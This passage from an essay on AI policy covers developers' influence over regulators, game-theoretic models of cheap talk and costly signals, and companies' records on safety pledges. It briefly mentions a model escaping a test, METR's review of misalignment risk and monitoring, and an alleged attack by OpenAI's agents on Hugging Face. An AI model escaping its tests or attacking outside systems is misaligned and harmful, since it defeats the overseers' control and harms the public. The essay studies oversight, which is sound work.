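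Tran and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance in comments sent to federal agencies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-funded participants gain by submitting large amounts of technical material. If information capture were happening in AI policy, comments from businesses might contain more technical evidence than comments from others.

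The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, which are files on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from organised campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a hand-labelled sample, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations. The researchers then compared different groups' comments, allowing for length and for differences between organisations and dockets.

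In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, civil society groups about nine, and universities nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

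Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. It is much weaker evidence that companies lack an advantage in information. A developer's most valuable knowledge is about its own unpublished models, and the developer may have no source to cite for it. One sentence about an internal test could influence an official more than ten journal articles. Tran and colleagues could not check this, because they did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether officials changed any rule as a result.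 Companies can also reach officials through lobbyists. In 2023, industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

### Are the warnings a commercial strategy?

Many critics of AI companies' influence over officials also suspect that the companies do not believe their own warnings. Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three versions of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In the first, companies exaggerate the risk that AI could kill everyone to make their products seem capable of business tasks such as paperwork. In the second, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third and most popular version, they want rules under which the government trusts only a few well-connected companies to build AI. Alexander gives three replies.

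Alexander begins with experts outside the companies, who are just as worried. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, and he says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

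Some people have also given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

These cases make it very unlikely that companies invented the fear. Companies fund a good deal of AI research, so academic opinion is not wholly independent of them, but their money does not all go to one side. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described executives who promote engineers for dismissing the risks.

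Alexander's second reply is that the leaders who give these warnings began giving them before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with other worried researchers in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. His 2026 plan for a joint slowdown seems to have developed from these ideas.

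The same is true of some of his competitors. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. Their later financial interests cannot have caused these earlier beliefs, though they can affect how the two men act on them. xAI has since sued to block Colorado's AI law. That law mainly concerned discrimination, so Musk could oppose it and still fear extinction, but his fear evidently did not guarantee that he would welcome regulation.

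The third reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". There is a case for this, because a company that calls its product dangerous invites strict rules and makes customers nervous, and it cannot control how the government responds. Anthropic had drawn attention to its models' hacking ability before the Commerce Department's order in June led it to switch off two of them.

Some commercial motives for a slowdown are sensible. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Suppose five developers each spend $20 billion a year to keep up with one another. If a common limit on the pace of development let each spend $15 billion without losing customers, each would save $5 billion a year. That saving would be just as attractive to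 people who sincerely feared the technology.

Alexander's replies are convincing against the claim that the warnings are fake, but developers who sincerely believe their warnings can still favor policies that benefit them. A founder who believes their company is more careful than its rivals will naturally conclude that the world is safer if the company stays ahead, and a rule that handicaps the rivals will then look like a safety measure. In Yandle's terms, the founder is both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that AI needs regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, a position that makes sense even if both companies are sincere.

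### Signs that a company wants more than safety

Lawmakers cannot observe a developer's motives for proposing a rule, but they can examine who would bear its costs and compare the cost to that developer with the cost to its rivals. An audit that costs every developer $50 million a year could still benefit a large developer if a smaller rival left the market and its customers brought the large developer $200 million.

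Which developers a rule hurts most also depends on its form. A licence with high fixed costs hurts the smallest developers most. If every developer has to wait equally long before using a new model, the leader may keep its lead. A cap on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI proposed a cap based on perplexity, and Anthropic's chief science officer criticised the measure. Before taking either company's advice, a legislator should ask whose models the cap would stop first.

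A threshold is suspect when it falls just above the size of the company that proposes it, or just low enough to cover a particular rival. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is not suspect in Anthropic's case, because the company's revenue was already well above it when it backed the bill. A developer that wanted to regulate only the frontier would also support raising a fixed computing threshold as computing becomes cheaper.

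A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of sincerity when the rule would hurt the company. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would support a light disclosure law, support for that law raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of strategic ones would support a rule that cost them a tenth of their revenue, support for that rule raises the chance to 89%.

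By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives, because complying with the law costs it little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to do it too. Anthropic's support for chip export controls is also hard to interpret. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but someone worried about a race with China might also want them.

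Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, so it helps to compare what a company says in public with what it does elsewhere. Lobbying records and the positions of a company's trade associations can reveal some of the difference, though few of the experts the researchers interviewed thought transparency alone would be enough to limit industry influence.

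A company can fail these tests and still be right about the rule, as the two developers who would profit from compulsory testing show.

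## What standing in rule-making means and whether conduct should affect it

Since a self-interested company can be right about a rule, lawmakers can't simply ignore the companies they distrust. They have to decide what role to give each one. A company's role in making rules is its standing in rule-making, and it takes five forms:

- **Being heard:** officials read the company's comments or let it testify.
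- **Being believed:** officials rely on its claims without checking them.
- **Having authority:** the company writes part of a rule, or checks whether others obey it.
- **Receiving lighter supervision:** the company faces fewer inspections or reporting duties than its competitors.
- **Being excluded:** officials refuse to hear the company or bar it from a particular role.

Officials should hear from a company even if its record is terrible, because it may be the only one that knows how its model escaped from a test. They should then check its account. An excellent record may justify believing a company's test results, but it doesn't give the company any special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

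### A company's record as evidence

The most common argument for letting conduct count has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials often have to rely on claims they cannot check.
2. A company's past behaviour helps to predict whether its claims are true and whether it will keep its promises.
3. Officials should therefore rely more on companies with better records.

Suppose officials think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 95% of a careful company's safety reports are accurate, compared with 60% of a careless company's. After five accurate reports, the chance that the company is careful rises from 50% to 91%. If the sixth report proves false, the chance falls to 55%, which erases almost all of the gain from the first five.

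The first premise limits the argument's scope, because the truth of a claim does not depend on who makes it. If Meta points out that two definitions in a bill contradict each other, a legislator can check by reading the bill, so Meta's record is irrelevant. But the legislator has little except that record to go on if Meta reports that a private test found no danger.

Sometimes a company can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable talk with cases in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a test shows whether a model's risk is low, medium or high, and a company can hide the result but not falsify it. A company with a low result will publish it. Officials will then assume that a silent company has a medium or high result, so a company with a medium result will publish too. Only companies with a high result will stay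 silent, so officials will learn every result without having to trust the companies. This fails if a company can plausibly say it never ran the test, which is a reason to make the test compulsory.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems that also apply, by analogy, to companies. First, power changes incentives. A company might keep its promises when breaking them would bring in $1 billion, but break them when doing so would bring in $100 billion. Second, intentions change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. For example, a ten-year record is weak evidence about a company that replaced its chief executive last month.

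### What an interested adviser can credibly say

Even a company that has never lied may be unable to convey much information to a legislator. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they bring the speaker no direct loss and the listener can't verify them. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

In a simple model, a legislator decides how much freedom to give AI developers, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no rules). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A company knows the right level, but the legislator does not. The legislator wants to choose that level, while the company wants one that is higher by *b*, its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wants.

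The company cannot credibly report the exact answer. If the legislator believed every report, a company with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. If the legislator expected this and subtracted 0.05, the company would exaggerate by more.

It can, however, credibly say roughly where the answer lies. The company names one of several intervals, and the legislator chooses the middle of it. For this to work, the company must never gain by naming a different interval. When the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the company must therefore like both middles equally. If the boundaries are *m*<sub>0</sub>, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on, this requires

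$$m_{i+1}-m_i=(m_i-m_{i-1})+4b$$

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 and leave some room for the first interval, so

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

The company can credibly send at most *N* distinct messages, where *N* is the largest whole number that meets this condition. Dean (2017) derives an equivalent condition in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

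At a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the company can send three: "between 0 and 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "between 0.47 and 1". These reduce the legislator's typical error from 0.29 to 0.13. At a bias of 0.25, even two messages would bring the left side to exactly 1, which is too high. The company can then only send the same message whatever the truth is, so the legislator learns nothing.

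The three intervals differ greatly in length. If this company says developers should have very little freedom, legislators can narrow the answer to an eighth of the scale, but if it asks for a lot of freedom, they can narrow it only to about half. Legislators therefore learn most from a company when it argues against its known interest.

In this model, a company's record is useful only if it helps the legislator estimate the company's bias. Crawford and Sobel assumed that the listener already knows the size of this bias, but a real legislator must estimate it from what the company stands to gain and what it has done before. If the company's interests are completely opposed to the legislator's, its statements convey no information, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes.

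The model also assumes a single question with answers on one scale. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) studied whether a listener can still learn from strongly biased experts, such as lobbyists, when there is more than one question. Suppose a developer wants the lightest possible rules but would find an audit for biological risks exactly as burdensome as one for cyber risks. It then has no reason to lie about which risk is greater. A legislator may therefore still learn from the developer which risk to regulate first, even if the developer's answer on whether to regulate is uninformative.

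### Signals that cost something

A company can also try to show its intentions through a costly signal, an expensive act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would not find it worthwhile. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls this the most famous solution to the problem of being believed when everyone knows you have a reason to bluff.

Suppose delaying a model costs a developer $500 million in sales. A sincere developer values the extra safety at $300 million, so its net loss is $200 million. An insincere developer places no value on safety, so it loses the full $500 million. If delaying earns officials' trust, and that trust is worth $400 million to either developer, only the sincere one will delay, and officials can tell the two apart.

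If officials reward good conduct more, so that their trust is worth $600 million, both developers will delay. The public gets two safer models, but officials can no longer tell which developer is sincere. The evidence argument and the incentive argument therefore conflict, because officials learn less about a company's motives from its good conduct when they reward that conduct more.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal to AI.

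| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test its models |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large testing facility |
| Instalment cost | Later, over a period of time | Continuing outside verification |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though it may earn the money back | Research into models that people can interpret more easily |

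Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest point out that an actor with bad intentions could behave well until breaking its word became profitable enough, and then break it. A sunk cost, by contrast, shows that the company cared enough to spend the money, but does nothing to hold it to its word afterwards.

Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of commitment show ethical intent only if they reliably go with ethical behaviour. Reece (2026) records in *Pacing the frontier* that when Amodei pledged in September to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, Altman replied the same day that OpenAI "will do the same". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't believe that Altman is. The pledge can't show whether Karpf is right, because both men made it. An observer would learn more from seeing which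 company let evaluators publish embarrassing findings.

In his November essay, Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice. A sacrifice reveals little about Anthropic's motives if it was unavoidable or if it suits the company's business, as Albergotti suspects a slowdown would.

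Promises that are free to make can still be useful when companies want the same thing. Dean gives the example of villagers who each decide whether to hunt. If they all hunt, each receives the same benefit, but if anyone stays home, the others waste their effort. Each knows only how much effort hunting would take them, and for some this may slightly outweigh the benefit. Without talking, nobody hunts. If they first announce "yes" or "no" and hunt only when everyone has said yes, they hunt whenever it benefits them all, and nobody gains by lying.

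If every developer would slow down as long as the others did, announcements could be enough to get them all to slow down. But a developer that would gain most by racing ahead while its rivals slowed down would agree and then race, so its rivals would need outside checks to protect themselves.

### Influence as a reward

Even a cynical company has a reason to behave well if good behaviour brings it something it wants, so the incentive argument does not depend on officials knowing companies' motives. The incentive works only if officials can observe the behaviour and the reward itself does no harm.

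The best-known version is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed in *Responsive regulation* to get past the debate between supporters of regulation and deregulation. Regulators arrange their measures in a pyramid, with cheap and cooperative ones such as persuasion at the bottom and the most coercive at the top. They start at the bottom and move up when a measure fails. On his website's *Responsive regulation* page, Braithwaite explains that companies cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can escalate. One of his examples is the pyramid Australian regulators used for nursing homes in the 1980s.

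Suppose a developer saves $4 million a year by skipping a test, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing. If the regulator only sends warnings, the developer will keep skipping the test. If the regulator responds with audits that cost the developer $20 million, skipping the test costs $10 million on average, which is more than the $4 million it saves, so the developer is better off complying. The regulator then rarely has to order the audits.

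For a frontier developer, the sanction at the top of the pyramid has to be very severe. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue for Anthropic. A fine that small would hardly affect the company, but an order to stop selling a model would.

Responsive regulation gives officials a reason to supervise a well-behaved company more lightly. The European Commission has offered something similar to companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, telling them they can count on "increased trust", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The theory gives much less support to letting companies take charge of the rules. Under the "enforced self-regulation" that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, businesses take a significant part in regulation, but *Regulatory Theory* explains that the state keeps a central role in setting norms, monitoring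 companies and enforcing the rules.

Lighter supervision also makes it harder to see whether the company still deserves it. If each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault, ten inspections a year have an 89% chance of finding it, and two have a 36% chance. A regulator that cuts inspections as a reward should keep some random ones, and quickly restore those it cut if something goes wrong.

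Braithwaite doubts that rewards work well in regulation, and concludes in *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) that punishment is more useful. He argues that a company in a competitive market usually cannot manipulate the reward and has to compete for it. A regulator has no competitors, so a company may find it easier to play games with the regulator than to improve. He still supports some encouragement, and *The essence of responsive regulation* (Braithwaite, 2011) puts a pyramid of "supports" beside the pyramid of sanctions.

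Rewards also encourage developers to favor visible safety work. A developer with $10 million for safety can publish an impressive report or fix weaknesses that no outsider will ever notice. If officials reward what they can see, it will choose the report. Rosenstock describes the general problem that a signal may stop meaning what it used to mean once people know it brings a reward.

Influence over the rules is an especially bad reward for good conduct, because a company that gained it could change what counts as good conduct and so keep earning the reward. Lighter supervision is safer because officials can withdraw it without changing the law.

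### Hypocrisy and the right to make demands

Philosophers have a different reason for caring about conduct. They call a person's right to blame others "standing to blame," and many think that hypocrites lose it. Fritz and Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* gives the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on a law school entrance test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she answers, "Who are you to blame me?" Kate did wrong, but Jeff seems to be in no position to complain.

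Fritz and Miller's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others for breaking a rule but not to blame themselves, and has no good reason for the difference.
2. Someone with that disposition denies that morality applies impartially, and therefore denies that people are moral equals.
3. Moral equality is what gives each person the right to blame others.
4. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is one that nobody can lose.
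5. A hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that rule.

They support the fourth premise with the example of a son who disowns his parents and later demands his inheritance. He can't base that demand on a relationship he has rejected.

R. Jay Wallace gave a related explanation in 2010. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism. Hypocrites protect themselves from it while exposing others to it, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own.

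Applied to AI, the argument would count against a developer that condemned its rivals for refusing outside testing while refusing it too, but not against every developer that had broken a promise. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who often lies through weakness of will and feels awful each time. She is not a hypocrite when she blames another liar, because she blames herself too. A developer that admitted its failure and asked for a law binding everyone, itself included, would be in a similar position. A developer that had lost its standing through hypocrisy could regain it by starting to judge itself as it judges others.

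Macalester Bell objects that people can blame others in a mean or arrogant way without losing the right to do so, and that we can learn from the morally corrupt as well as from the pure. Fritz and Miller reply that meanness and arrogance need not involve denying equality. They add that Bell confuses the right to blame with the value of blame, which may have good results even when it comes from a hypocrite.

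That reply makes their argument much less useful to a legislator, who mainly wants to know whether a proposed rule would work, because a hypocrite's proposal may work well. Even if the argument is right, it only limits what a company may demand of others on moral grounds, and gives officials no reason to stop listening to the company.

The moral equality account of hypocrisy is also hard to apply to a corporation, because an argument from the equality of persons fits individuals better than companies. Isserow and Klein explain hypocrisy as undermining one's own claim to moral authority, which is easier to imagine a company doing. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality account against three recent challenges.

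*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that questioning people's standing matters only because it can help us understand the wrong they complain about. If a developer calls incident reports essential but does not file its own, officials should ask why, because the reports may be less useful or more expensive than the developer says. Officials can investigate this without deciding whether the developer is a hypocrite.

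### Judging conduct fairly

Every argument for rewarding or trusting good conduct assumes that officials can recognise it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete.

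Judging developers by the number of incidents they report can reward those that underreport. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and reports eight, while another has twenty and reports two. An official who counts public reports will think the second developer is four times as safe, although it had twice as many incidents. The official would do better to reward the share of known incidents that a company reported itself, but this works only if someone else discovers the incidents it didn't report.

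Observers also disagree about what good conduct is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial sacrifice, and criticises other choices. He concludes that people's opinion of it depends on which parts they care about most and what they think would be enough. An official who had to reduce that mixed record to a single grade would be making a political judgement.

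That gives officials an opportunity to punish critics. Suppose two developers file reports late, and only one has testified against the agency's new rule. If the agency sends extra inspectors only to that one, it can say it is responding to poor conduct. American law provides some protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas rubbish collector could sue county officials for allegedly ending his contract because he criticised them. But a company has to prove the motive, which is difficult when the official can also cite a legitimate reason.

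Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that regulators like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want. Inspectors can use that autonomy to be lenient after an honest mistake, but they can also abuse it to punish companies they resent. Legislators can reduce this risk by defining good conduct in advance, excluding political opinions from the definition, and allowing appeals. Officials could still consider a company's lobbying when deciding whether to believe its statements. If a company tells the public one thing and legislators another, officials can reasonably doubt its next statement without sending it more inspectors.

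### Good conduct gives no mandate

Unlike the objections about measurement, Karpf's objection to letting Amodei set the pace of AI would remain even if officials could judge conduct perfectly. He thinks that Amodei has a conscience and is right about the dangers of commercial competition, but that letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake even if its leaders mean well.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) bases part of its case on incentives. Karpf writes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that Anthropic's proposals all happen to benefit the company, which can revise them when they get in its way.

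Karpf's main example is the outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose severe penalties. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

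He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Karpf wants regulators to act as the companies' adversaries and hold them liable when their products hack websites. He is right that voluntary evaluators are a poor substitute for this, but they may be better than no evaluators while Congress decides. His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is also less convincing since November, when Amodei called for a law that would require evaluators and leave companies' existing liability in place.

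The democratic objection applies even if a company has no conflict of interest. Deciding how fast AI should develop means deciding how much danger to accept in return for faster cures and economic growth. Reasonable people can disagree widely about that trade, as Charles Jones's model of extinction illustrates. An honest developer may know more than anyone else about how large the danger is, but its honesty doesn't make its judgment about how much danger to accept better than other people's. Voters who disagree with that judgment also can't remove the company's chief executive.

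Legislatures give some authority to unelected private bodies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for American public companies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule it, and Congress can overrule them both. An association of AI developers could draft technical standards on the same terms. Officials would need enough expertise of their own to notice when a draft favoured the developers who wrote it, and they would probably have to hire experts away from the developers at the salaries Karpf describes.

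## What developers promised, did and lobbied for

Officials who want to judge a developer by its record have to separate broken promises from revised policies and ordinary business. A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said while the promise still stands. It revises a policy if it announces new terms and then acts on them. Buying chips is ordinary business, even if critics dislike it, unless the company promised not to. A revision is usually less serious than a broken promise, but it is nearly as serious if the company drops a promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

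### The White House pledges

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more signed later, but xAI was not among them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024.

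Researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the relevant staff use its model weights. Two of them independently answered every question for each company, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They gave credit only for what a company had published itself. OpenAI got credit on 25 of the 30 questions (83%), Anthropic on 24, Google on 23 and Meta on 20. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top three are too close to rank, because the two researchers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers and a single answer moves a score by 3.3 percentage points.

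The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.) Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI lost a point because it had not shown that it gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

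A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, and a detailed account might help a thief. A high score doesn't prove that the pledges changed anything either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance.

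### Grades for safety practice

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also covers xAI. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades leave out the break-ins of that summer.

| Company | White House conditions met, of 30 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | C+ | B- |
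| OpenAI | 25 | C | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 23 | C | C |
| Meta | 20 | D+ | C- |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | Did not sign | F | D |

No company got better than a D+ for its plans to keep control of very capable AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The reviewers also thought the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' business conduct and positions on legislation justified.

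The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which may partly explain its F. The French developer Mistral, which also failed, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so OpenAI can't check whether this affected its grade.

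The two assessments ranked the companies in nearly the same order, although they used different methods and Wang's team had no obvious stake in the result. Both relied heavily on what companies disclose, so they are better evidence of openness than of safety.

### Promises that companies broke

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

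The wording of OpenAI's promise left it some room, because a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 would be only 2% of its total if that total grew tenfold. OpenAI could also say that it had until 2027 and that other teams took over the work. But it did not publish figures showing that those teams got the computing power instead, so it appears to have broken its promise.

Several companies have published safety reports late or not at all. The White House pledges included a report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on it about three weeks later, saying that the early release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, it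 said, the model was not at the frontier.

xAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, missed its own deadline in May for the final version, and delivered it in August. It also released Grok 4 in July 2025 about six weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Meta published its framework on time. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

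Some of these lapses matter more than others. A three-day delay in a test that finds nothing hardly matters. A report that appears six weeks after a release is much less useful, because customers have already decided whether to trust the model. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 may be fair, but it also shows that a company can avoid a pledge about "significant" models by deciding for itself which ones are significant. California's SB 53 now settles part of this by setting a threshold and requiring the report by the time of release.

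### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. Version 3, issued in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, but how much it will slow down depends partly on what its competitors do.

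The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. The reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost". For example, since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may lose its business without making anyone safer, as in the example of the two developers who skipped safety tests. A promise to slow down only if competitors do too avoids this problem, but it is of little use unless outsiders can check that every developer keeps it.

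The argument against the change is that the original promise was useful mainly because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive. People took jobs at Anthropic, and legislators listened to the company, partly because of that promise. Anthropic changed the policy openly, so the change was not a deception. Even so, officials should now give less weight to its promises to act alone, including the 14-day wait it adopted in November.

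Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework", which critics consider weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If California can enforce only the compliance framework under SB 53, Anthropic could break a stricter promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without risking a fine under that law.

### Evaluators, dismissed staff and a lawsuit

In one of its new risk reports, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, an outside group, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".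 After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review hurts Anthropic's reputation for careful risk assessment but helps its reputation for openness, because the company let an outsider see the evidence and publicly criticize it. A legislator who had read only the risk report would have reached the right conclusion, but partly for the wrong reasons. The reasons matter because models' limited capability will not keep people safe for long.

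A dispute at OpenAI also involves METR. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

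Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the rules allowed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff afraid to talk to evaluators, who would then learn less. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the government or to their managers, but METR is a private organisation.

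California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled. A judgment against OpenAI would show that the company was careless, but not that it had broken a promise.

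### Positions on three laws

Developers began lobbying on the EU AI Act well before it passed. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine published in 2023. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. Sam Altman was calling for AI regulation around the world when the documents came out, so they gave critics an early example of a gap between OpenAI's public statements and its lobbying. The two positions did not completely contradict each other, because someone can want strict rules for future superintelligence and light ones for the models of 2022.

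OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that the United States should license the most capable models. Two years later, under a new administration, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He changed his position openly, but a legislator who had relied on his first statement would have misjudged what OpenAI would later support.

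Readers can directly compare the companies' positions on the Californian bills and on the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed it | Signed |
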